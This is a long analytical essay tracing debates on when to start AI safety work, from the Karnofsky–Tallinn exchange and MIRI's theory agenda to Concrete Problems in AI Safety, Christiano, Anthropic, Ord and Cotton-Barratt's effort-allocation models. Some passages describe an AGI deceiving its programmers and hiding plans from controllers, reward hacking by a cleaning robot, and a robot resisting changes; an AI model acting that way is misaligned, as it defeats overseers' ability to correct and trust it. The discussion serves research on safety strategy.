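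Tallinn had already argued in the emails that a programmer could easily turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that carried out its suggestions. He thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no harmful side effects and never be used to make another kind of AGI. Karnofsky replied that nobody would turn the tool into an agent until they were very confident it was safe, and that anyone reckless enough to do it for power wouldn't bother with a theory of safety.

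Karnofsky was wrong about the default form of advanced AI, because developers have since turned language models, which at first only produced text, into agents that act on their own. He may still have been right about the institute's theory, which the developers who built these agents might not have found useful. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft of the critique and said he generally agreed with the complaints or thought the institute had not answered them in clear writing.

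### Russell's asteroid

Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will come. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on a solution. People would start at once because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

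Russell also thought that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Hardly anyone expects to move billions of people to Mars, but people were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

He is right that safety work isn't necessarily too early just because AGI is far off. If AGI arrives in 2060 and preparation takes 30 years, the work has to begin by 2030. But the 30 years start only when people can do useful work. If that isn't possible until 2045, starting earlier won't help, and the preparation will be half finished when AGI arrives.

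In the asteroid example, astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and everyone would agree on what success meant. Ng's complaint was that AI safety had nothing comparable. Russell's reply assumes that useful work can be done now, which is the point in dispute, so it can't refute Ng without examples of such work. But it does show that, to argue for waiting, Ng would also need a reason to think useful work will become possible early enough for people to finish it.

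The Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell recalled in an earlier article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a technology is centuries away. But it doesn't show that anyone could have done useful work on reactor safety in August 1933.

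### Theory without feedback

Karnofsky also argued in his 2012 critique against relying on an untested theory of safety. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were safe. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one meant "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

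Karnofsky quoted a comparison with cryptography by the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai. Even after decades of work on how to do such proofs, cryptographers sometimes proved that a system was secure and then discovered that the proof, or their formal definition of security, was wrong. Karnofsky's argument is a strong one against relying on theory alone, but a weaker one against doing theory early, because researchers could test the results once they had suitable machines.

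Readers of MIRI's agenda made the stronger claim that nobody could develop the theory without such machines. When Soares announced the agenda on LessWrong in December 2014, one reader replied that safety and capability "must co-evolve". The reader thought MIRI should at least monitor the development of more capable systems, and perhaps take part in it, because they had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

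Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but no prototype of a generally intelligent system existed, and there might not be one for some time. He thought it imprudent to neglect safety until then, and cited Shannon's work on chess as an example of theory that came before a practical machine. A reader replied that engineers of bridges and aircraft knew the basic laws of physics but still had to experiment, because materials and airflow caused complications that they couldn't calculate from those laws. Soares accepted this too, and said that theory needs experiments both before and after it.

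He didn't start with experiments because he didn't think existing systems were close enough to AGI for practical work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. He expected AGI to take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks". MIRI tried to choose problems that would arise under any design, but its decision to put theory first depended partly on his forecast about which designs would not be enough.

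### Whether there was a theory to find

Another reader, Mark Friedenbach, questioned whether MIRI was looking for something that existed. He argued that the human mind, the only known general intelligence, is a collection of rules of thumb and ways of learning new ones. He saw no evidence that these rules approximate some ideal function, and compared the search for one to the search for El Dorado. People have no general solution to the problems on MIRI's list, such as how to reason about actions they won't take, so he concluded that a machine could match or surpass people without one.

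Soares agreed that a practical machine would have to keep learning new heuristics, but he asked what the heuristics were supposed to achieve. He argued that anyone who can explain how to build such a machine with limited computing power should also be able to explain how to build it with unlimited power, since that is strictly easier. He had never seen an explanation that would reliably work even with unlimited power, so he thought people were still confused about intelligence.

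The reasoning is sound within limits. A program that runs on a small computer will also run on a large one. But people can build something that works before they can explain it, as Soares acknowledged. He thought people could reach general intelligence by adding one mechanism after another, somewhat as evolution did. He expected such a machine to have a jumble of desires unlike that of humans, and to manipulate and deceive its programmers by default.

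By then they mostly disagreed about whether *safe* AGI needed a theory. Friedenbach thought its builders could model it on human psychology, keep it confined, and then "test and iterate". In his view, it wouldn't even know deception was possible unless someone taught it. He noted that children under three or four can't keep track of another person's false beliefs.

Kaj Sotala, who had co-written a survey of responses to the risks of AGI, replied that the machine wouldn't need a general concept of deception. It would only have to notice that its controllers stop plans they know about and dislike. Keeping them unaware would then become one more step towards its goal. He also doubted that people would keep the machine confined, because traders and armies were already giving computers more autonomy to act faster than their rivals.

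If Sotala is right, tests could reassure people about a machine that is hiding its plans. Alexander used heroin to illustrate a similar problem. Animal brains had hundreds of millions of years to evolve a defence against it and never did, because nothing before humans was intelligent enough to make pure heroin. A design can work well at one level of intelligence and fail at a higher one. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on experiments with weak systems, but it doesn't show that theory would do better, since a theorist can also overlook a danger that nobody has seen.

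Friedenbach wanted MIRI to engage with projects that were already trying to build general intelligence. He named five, including CogPrime, a design that links many specialised pattern recognisers and learned procedures. None of the five led to the leading systems of 2026. If MIRI had taken his advice in 2014, it would have had real systems to study, but probably the wrong ones.

### Problems for a cleaning robot

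In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed to study the machine learning that people were already using. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case in which designers had a certain task in mind but the system they built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They described five problems that they thought were ready for experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

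| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Its goal leaves out other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Its goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out someone's phone because it can't ask about every object | People can't check its work often enough |
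| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | It learns by trying things out |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaners in an office | Its training doesn't match its new surroundings |

Amodei was the same person who had doubted the image of the bomb in 2011. He and his colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation and was unnecessary for discussing accidents. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and expected their own to help with both short-term and long-term risks. The problems partly overlapped, though. Amodei and his colleagues noted that reward hacking is a generalization of wireheading, one of the three problems Alexander had described.

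The treatment of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" resembles MIRI's attempts to design a suspend button. The simplest idea is to penalise a robot for the distance between the world's present state and its initial state, written d(sᵢ, s₀). But the robot would then resist every change, including changes made by people. A better measure compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it does nothing. This measure also fails in some cases, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

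Another approach penalises the robot's influence over its surroundings. One measure of this influence, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that the robot's possible actions could carry about its future state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a button which cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot with this penalty might also smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

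They found these flaws by reasoning, as MIRI's researchers had done with θ. Unlike MIRI, they could also propose experiments on existing systems. One was to train a speech recognition system on standard recordings and then test whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems were usually overconfident. Researchers could measure their progress by checking whether they had fixed this without making the system worse on the original recordings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases.

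MIRI theorists were moving in the same direction. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas on how to keep increasingly intelligent and autonomous learning systems aligned with their operators' interests.

### Christiano's bet on known techniques

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, made the general case for this kind of work in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would apply known techniques, probably including reinforcement learning, with far more computing power. He put the chance that people would build AGI this way at more than 10%.

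Christiano rejected the view that safety research could wait until people knew how AGI would be built, because in the prosaic AGI scenario they already knew roughly how. By definition, prosaic AGI would arrive without any great new insight that might also solve the safety problem. Researchers in 2016 could write a program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and many adjustments, but they had no idea how to write one that would reliably carry out human wishes. Christiano thought that having the AI in front of them might make their work several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea to knowing what to do.

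He also put a limit on how much less valuable work is when the design of AGI is unknown. Suppose AGI will use one of several designs, each needing a completely different approach to safety, and the most likely design has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that design today has a chance *p* of having chosen correctly, while one who waits until the design is known is sure to choose correctly. Knowing the design therefore makes an hour of work at most 1/*p* times as valuable on average. If *p* is 25%, the limit is four. If having the real system also makes researchers four times as efficient, an hour of later work is worth up to 16 hours of early work.

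When a reader asked about the formula, Christiano acknowledged that someone who guessed badly might achieve far less than this average suggests. The formula also requires a design that people can name and consider reasonably likely. Christiano applied it to large decisions about architecture, where he saw only a few possibilities. Ng and Karnofsky in effect thought that *p* was tiny for AGI as a whole. If *p* were 2%, the limit would be 50.

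Christiano had two replies to that kind of doubt. He expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI, so the work would keep some of its value even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way to build AGI, could have given a 10 to 20% probability to the methods Christiano had in mind. This was easier to say in 2016, after deep learning had succeeded, than it would have been in 1990.

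Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought this claim was too hard to prove for anyone to be confident in it. If it was true, he wanted strong evidence as soon as possible, so that developers would know they couldn't quickly solve the problem after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

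The sceptics had asked for a clear target and real systems. In 2016, researchers willing to bet that AGI would resemble machine learning had both. This removed part of the original dispute, because they could start early and still work from a particular design. A sceptic who rejected their work had to argue that existing systems were too unlike AGI for the results to carry over. Soares had said much the same in 2014, but he used it as a reason to start with theory, while Ng saw no productive work to do.

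### From existing systems to the frontier

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues proposed safety experiments on ordinary systems for speech or image recognition. Amodei, Olah and others founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argued for experiments, but held that safety research needed "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones available. Anthropic called this need a major reason for its existence.

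Anthropic acknowledged that experimental research doesn't always need the largest models, but gave four reasons why safety research needed them. Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need large models to show this convincingly.

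The first reason poses a problem for the 2016 programme. If the worst problems appear only near human level, experiments on the speech recognisers of 2016 could not have revealed them, and Karnofsky's advice to wait for better tools looks more sensible. The reasons also show only that researchers need access to frontier models, and a university or a public institute could study models built by others.

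Anthropic admitted that its position involved a difficult trade-off, because research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it at first for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Critics see the safety argument as an excuse to build ever more capable AI for profit and status. Others point out that the strategy is especially risky if alignment turns out to be nearly impossible, a scenario the company itself took seriously.

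A later justification depends less on what research needs. In December 2025, the commenter kouteiheika on the forum Hacker News quoted a passage attributed to Anthropic that describes the company's work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The commenter was scornful and pointed to the company's work with the American military. The quoted argument could hold even if researchers could do all their safety work on small models, but it fails if the company's presence speeds up the race.

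In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, current in 2026, Anthropic expects AI to improve rapidly and sees a need to "quickly and dramatically improve our state of preparedness". It aims, among other things, to ensure that its models don't cause harm on their own initiative. Safety and capability are developing together in this approach, as the reader told Soares in 2014 that they must. Researchers have the real systems that MIRI lacked, but they have to find and fix the problems while the companies that built those systems are building the next ones.

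## The case for building the field first and leaving specific research for later

Like MIRI's researchers, Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, wanted people to start work decades before AGI arrived. But he proposed that they spend the next ten years mainly on choosing the right direction and building up the effort, and do more of the research on specific risks, such as AGI, in the decades after that.

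Ord's essay was about existential risks in general, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and used AI as the main example. It was published through the Global Priorities Project and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can.

### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She could waste some of that work in several ways:

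- Another risk may turn out to matter more than AI.
- She may have worked on a less important part of the AI problem, or policy may have mattered more than technical research.
- Mainstream AI researchers may have done the same work anyway.
- Tools that people build later may make the work much easier.

He doesn't blame her for failing to foresee any of this, but he thinks she left too much to luck, because she could have waited until she knew more. This problem, nearsightedness, makes it hard to tell early on what form a danger will take, how likely it is, and what would help. So, other things being equal, a year of work on a danger is worth more the later it comes.

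MIRI's filters made some of this waste less likely, but its researchers couldn't use them to judge whether AI was the greatest risk, or whether technical research would help more than policy. Ord doesn't discuss how much better than average a carefully chosen agenda might do.

### What gains from an early start

But Ord describes several kinds of work that are worth more when done early. One is course setting. For example, effective altruists might be training many specialists in one risk when they should be building up people and money they could use against any risk. They would waste less if they noticed this sooner.

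A small field is also easy to redirect. According to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt on 27 October 2013. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky begins by saying that the three visitors often thought MIRI's strategy was bad but didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. These five people could have redirected a large part of the world's work on the subject in one conversation, which would have been much harder once the field employed hundreds.

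Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability that takes little effort to maintain. Someone who needs a university degree should get it early in their career, so they have more years to use it. Ord's other examples are better time management, political influence, and changes that make an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord expected much more from movement building, because recruits can recruit others. He thought a movement could grow by 10% a year or more until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest. He also thought one extra hour of this work early on could well produce a hundred hours later. One hour becomes a hundred in 30 years if the movement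 grows by about 17% a year, but at that rate it becomes only about six in 12 years.

Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, advocates and political influence, because people can use them for whatever turns out to be most important. Ord accepted one reason, serial depth, for doing some of the research itself early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay.

### Growth that levels off

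Ord distinguishes sustained exponential growth from growth that soon levels off. An organisation might raise $10,000 a year, improve its methods, and then raise $1 million a year but never grow further. He suggests treating the second kind as self-improvement, since the organisation gains a lasting ability that doesn't keep multiplying.

The effect of a delay depends on whether the field's growth has a limit. Suppose a field doubles in size every five years. If nothing limits it, starting five years late leaves it half as large at every later date. If it can never have more than a thousand members, starting late only postpones the year it reaches a thousand. As long as that still happens well before AGI, the field is just as large in the final years, when Ord expected specific research to be most valuable. Delay does the most damage if the field would still be growing when AGI arrives.

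Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded that effects on growth are a key consideration for a young movement, while direct work is usually better for a mature one. He also distinguished people's awareness of a movement from their inclination towards it. If a movement's final size depends on how well people think of it, avoiding needless controversy can matter more than publicity. AI safety in 2015 was probably such a movement, since Ng and LeCun had heard of the concern and were unimpressed.

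### A tenth and ten times

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that work on growth, or on finding a better direction, could produce ten times as much value.

He doesn't derive these numbers, and he doesn't specify the baseline for the second one. If he meant that field-building was ten times as valuable as specific research done in 2014, it would be worth no more than research done later, and a donor would do better to invest the money and wait. His example of the hour that becomes a hundred suggests he meant ten times as valuable as later research. In that case, an hour of field-building in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year.

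Christiano's 2016 formula provides a rough check on Ord's figure of a tenth. If ignorance of AGI's design were the only problem, early work would be worth less than a tenth of later work only if the most likely design had a probability below 10%, or if having real systems also made researchers more efficient. Ord's figure is less extreme than it first looks because it also accounts for work on the wrong risk, duplicated work and the better tools available later. It is still a guess about an average, and the researchers he wanted to persuade could reasonably have thought their own projects were better than average.

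### An illustration with 60 researcher-years

This example takes its two main multipliers from Ord, and the other numbers are invented. A funder can pay for 60 researcher-years over 30 years. A researcher-year of specific research counts as 1 in the last ten years before AGI, 0.3 when AGI is 10 to 20 years away, and 0.1 when it is more than 20 years away. A researcher-year of field-building in the first decade brings in recruits who do ten researcher-years of specific research in the third decade. Only the first 15 researcher-years of field-building have this effect, because the field then reaches its plateau. Without that limit, the funder would do best to spend everything on field-building.

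| Plan | AGI after 30 years | AGI after 12 years, no warning | AGI after 12 years, two years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific research at a steady rate | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| All specific research in the third decade | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Field-building first, then specific research in the third decade | 195 | 0 | 39 |
| Field-building first, with the funder's own research spread evenly | 171 | 16 | 46 |

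Over 30 years, steady research is worth 20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 1 = 28. The plan closest to Ord's advice is worth 195, with 15 × 10 = 150 from the recruits and 45 from the funder's remaining researcher-years. Waiting raises the total from 28 to 60, and field-building raises it to 195, so most of the gain comes from growing the field.

If AGI arrives after 12 years, the steady plan loses only a quarter of its value. It has funded far less research by then, but most of that research took place within ten years of AGI and so counts in full. Ord's tenth depends on how long before AGI the research is done, so a funder who is wrong about the date of AGI is also wrong about the discount. The two plans that saved all their research for the third decade have produced none by then. With two years' warning, however, they can start research early at the yearly rate planned for that decade, and the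 plan with recruits overtakes the steady plan.

That result is fragile because it assumes that the field reaches full size within ten years. If the field grew by 8% a year, enough to grow tenfold in 30 years, the third plan's field-building would have multiplied labour only two and a half times by year 12. The plan's value with two years' warning would then fall from 39 to about 17, less than that of steady research. The last column also assumes that many people can achieve as much in two years as fewer people could with the same total labour over a longer period.

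In the last row of the table, the funder compromises by building the field while also doing some research throughout. This loses about an eighth of the value if AGI takes 30 years, but it produces some research even if AGI comes early without warning.

### Research that builds the field

Ord allowed for some early research on specific problems. People might need it to find out whether a risk is credible or which parts of it deserve attention, or to earn enough academic respect to bring mainstream researchers into the field. It also helps with fundraising and recruitment, because a movement that stays too abstract for long would be very hard to keep together. Ord thought these exceptions fit his overall picture, since in each case people would do the research for its effects on direction or growth.

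Ord's reasoning nevertheless allows for much of what the theorists were already doing. MIRI's *2013 in Review* explains that in early 2013 MIRI moved from a mixture of research and public outreach to an almost exclusive focus on technical research. By Ord's reasoning this was field-building, though it looks like the opposite of his advice, because it also helped MIRI recruit. MIRI had chosen technical work partly because it attracts exceptionally bright young people more than forecasting or philosophy does. Its research workshops also found people to hire, and it expected to take on two of the participants in the first half of 2014.

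A commenter on Ord's essay argued in July 2014 that a movement needs interesting research to form around, because one that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk instead of people who want to do it. They added that concrete work also helps with course setting, since it teaches things that abstract planning can't. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion in 2015 about promising areas with no track record, which AI safety was at the time. He thought direct work that shows useful work is possible may be one of the most effective ways to build a movement in such areas.

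Still, Ord's exceptions don't justify all of MIRI's programme. A field needs some good results to show newcomers, but each further result probably adds less to its reputation, whereas the theorists wanted as much progress as possible before AGI arrived. MIRI also looked for problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, which is a poor way to find problems that will impress ordinary AI researchers. A funder who wanted those researchers' respect would have preferred the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 to a new decision theory.

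People can also go only so far in doing research for the sake of its side effects. MIRI found in 2013 that researchers made more progress on Friendly AI when they thought of their work as Friendly AI research. Able people may not want to join a programme if its sponsors value it mainly as an advertisement.

### Growth and dilution

Ord himself warned that a movement which grows too fast may attract people who add more noise than substance, change its core values or become more likely to collapse. In a foreword he added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt admitted that his analysis had left out another drawback of growth. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so a movement that doubles in size may produce much less than twice the value. He thought the ideal community for some problems might be quite small and consist mostly of the people best placed to contribute.

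This affects Ord's multiplier, because ten hours of recruits' labour are worth ten of a founder's only if the recruits are as good at the work. If they contribute a third as much per hour, their ten hours are worth about three of the founder's.

Hbesceli, who managed grants to local organisers at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from 2018 to 2021, makes a more recent criticism in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026). The programme judged these grants mainly by whether group members had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited them. Hbesceli now considers this a mistake and thinks the focus on growth has helped make effective altruism more ideological and less interested in the truth.

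If that is right, two parts of Ord's advice conflict, because a movement that selects recruits for agreement will find it harder to notice that it is going in the wrong direction. However, the criticism is one insider's judgement about effective altruism as a whole, and hbesceli says it is difficult to tell exactly what effect the incentive had.

### When to stop building

A movement that puts growth first might never get to the work it grew for. Ord wanted the emphasis on growth and direction to last about a decade, with more of the effort moving to specific research from around 2024. But he favored waiting because AGI was far away, and people judge that distance by forecasts. Müller and Bostrom warned that forecasts tend to put AI about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. If that always holds, a movement that trusted forecasts would have concluded in 2024 that it was still too early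 for specific research, and would conclude the same in 2034.

Long chains of preparation can also fail. Suppose a grant pays to train organisers, who start student groups, which find members, who become researchers. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 41% of the time. A tenfold return would still make the grant worthwhile, but the funder might not learn for many years that a step had failed. The July 2014 commenter pointed out that a movement may disband or its members may lose interest in the meantime, and saw this as a reason to use people's labour while it is available.

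This suggests that a movement should always keep some people on specific research, if only so that someone can tell when that research has become more valuable. Growth may still have been the right priority in 2014, when the whole field spent less than $2 million a year.

### The verdict from 2026

On 16 January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the EA Forum to feature, chose Ord's essay, although it was almost 12 years old and he usually picks posts from the previous few weeks. He asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly in the decade after the essay, or should have done more to build up funding, power, general expertise and the community. He added a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research.

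Three people explained their answers. Mjreard was wary of questioning an apparent success, but thought that effective altruism still had too little talent and power for big problems, and that the efforts that helped it grow had several times lost people and resources to other things. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth copying the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer rested largely on the view that people who expect AGI soon have more influence on the discussion than their arguments deserve. All three were discussing effective altruism in general, and none tried to estimate what the same people and money would have achieved in AI safety under a different plan.

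Ord returned to the question of timing in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. The median is 24 years after his first essay, so by his own forecast he wasn't far wrong about the wait. But by transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI, and mentions an article in *Nature* that argued they do. By that lower standard, the wait lasted about 12 years.

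Ord still favours projects that take many years to produce results. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help. Ord also cites Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 and whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members. Both are good examples of compounding growth, but he chose them because they succeeded, just as Soares chose Turing and Shannon.

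In a July interview (Wiblin 2026), Ord accepted that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI is more concrete and more neglected, and prepares for the time when society is least ready. He rejected the advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, and wanted different people to specialise in different time horizons. The EA Forum topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* also recommends a mixture. It cites nearsightedness as a reason to concentrate on risks that may come soon, because people can aim their efforts at those more accurately. In 2014 Ord had used the same fact to argue for postponing specific research, assuming that most of the risk was decades away.

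Ord also now gives more weight to how neglected AI safety is. In *Broad Timelines*, he says it is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that the work will produce results too late. The point would have been even stronger in 2014, when far fewer people worked on AI safety, but his original essay left it out. He added a version of it after Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if a risk arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher will have made more difference.

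## The case for preparing for early arrival: the 2015 model of how to divide effort

Cotton-Barratt based his 2015 report for FHI, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, on his point about neglect. Someone who begins a career in 2030 can help prepare for AGI in 2060, but not for AGI in 2028. Little work would therefore go into preparing for early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI-soon work, which assumes human-level AI within 20 years, with AI-later work, which assumes it is 20 to 70 years away. He put the boundary at 20 years because he thought the best strategies might diverge around that point. He left out AI more than 70 years away because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in that case.

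Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord that if AI was far off, early effort should go mainly to field-building, which could take decades to produce results. If AI was close, he thought people should work directly on technical problems, such as how to give a machine good values. They might also have to assume something about the machine's design, so that they could at least solve the problem for some designs. He suggested separate efforts for the two scenarios instead of a single strategy for both. The possibility of early arrival is a reason to start at once, but it supports working on one likely design at least as well as it supports MIRI's theoretical work.

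### Logarithmic returns

To compare the scenarios, Cotton-Barratt needed a rule for how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. He had derived one in an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty. He supposed that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, so that *D* units of work solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. For some problems, people don't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test for this is that they wouldn't put more than a 30% chance on *D* lying between *X* and 10*X*, for any *X*.

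He then treated every doubling between the lowest plausible difficulty, *a*, and the highest, *b*, as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that a total of *x* units is enough is then

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and one more unit raises that chance by about

1 / (x × ln(b/a)).

Suppose making AGI safe will take somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Then 100 researcher-years give a 25% chance, 1,000 give 50% and 10,000 give 75%. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points when the total is 100, but only about 0.011 when it is 1,000.

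The total counts all the work people will have done by the time AI arrives, not just the work done so far. A researcher who took up the AI-later problem in 2015 might have been among the first. But if others went on to do 10,000 researcher-years of work on it, that person's first year only raised the final total from 10,000 to 10,001.

In another essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the rule from single problems to whole research fields. He assumed that a field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. If people solve the easier problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty yields roughly the same total benefit as the step before but takes ten times as much effort. He warned that this pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety in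 2015 was near its beginning.

The rule also gives no chance of success if the total work is below the lowest plausible difficulty, *a*. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that always takes 1,000 units of work. If people have time for only 500 units, they can't succeed, and one more unit doesn't help. If AGI safety is like this and AGI comes very early, the lack of earlier work makes the problem hopeless rather than one where a little extra work helps a lot.

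### The first model

Let S be the AI-soon problem and L the AI-later problem. The value of an extra unit of work on either one, *v*, is the probability that people will face the problem, *p*, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it, *m*:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

Under logarithmic returns, *m* is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work that the problem will receive before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt also allowed for nearsightedness by making *m* proportional to *n*/*r*, where *n* is the relevance of a unit of work done now. Dividing one value by the other gives

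v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The three terms are:

- p(S)/p(L), how likely AI-soon is compared with AI-later;
- n(S)/n(L), how relevant present work on AI-soon is compared with present work on AI-later;
- r(L)/r(S), how much total work AI-later will receive, if that scenario comes true, compared with what AI-soon will receive if it comes true.

He asked researchers at FHI for estimates and used the medians:

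0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

An extra unit of AI-soon work was therefore worth about three times as much as one of AI-later work. Probability alone favours AI-later work by about 4.5 to 1, and adjusting for nearsightedness only reduces this to 3 to 1. AI-soon work is still worth more because the researchers expected ten times as much work to go into the AI-later problem.

That last term is hard to estimate because nobody knows the totals. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the calculation should use the average of 1/*r*, not 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose a problem is equally likely to receive 10 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average total is 505, but the average of 1/*r* is about 25 times as large as 1/505, because an extra year is worth much more if the total is only 10. Uncertainty about how much work others will do therefore makes extra work more valuable on average.

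The full model in his appendix adds a term for the spread of plausible difficulties for each problem. He left it out of the simple version because it was unlikely to change much. Even if one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude and the other's within three, the term would only reach 2.

### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt considered this its most questionable assumption, and Ord's case for field-building depends on it being false. Cotton-Barratt's second model therefore goes to the other extreme and assumes that all work attracts more work, so the total work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives.

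Suppose people have so far done 10 researcher-years on AI-soon and 30 on AI-later. One more raises the first total by 10% and the second by about 3%. If each total keeps growing at its own rate, it will still be 10% or 3% larger when AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, a 10% increase is worth the same whether the total is a hundred or a million, so the date no longer matters. The value of an extra unit depends only on *h*, the amount of work that people have already done on the problem:

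v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so AI-later work is worth about one and a half times as much as AI-soon work.

In this formula, the benefit of the extra unit comes from the later work it attracts, so nearsightedness doesn't appear. The second model also assumes that neither field's growth levels off before AI arrives, which Cotton-Barratt thought unrealistic and too favourable to AI-later. If growth does level off, an early boost fades and the first model is closer to the truth. The second model also assumes that work on one problem doesn't attract people to the other. He thought this was unrealistic too, but couldn't tell which side it favoured.

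### How much the estimates decide

Few people supplied estimates, and they disagreed widely.

| Term | Estimates from FHI researchers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), probability | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S), total work by the time AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S), work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

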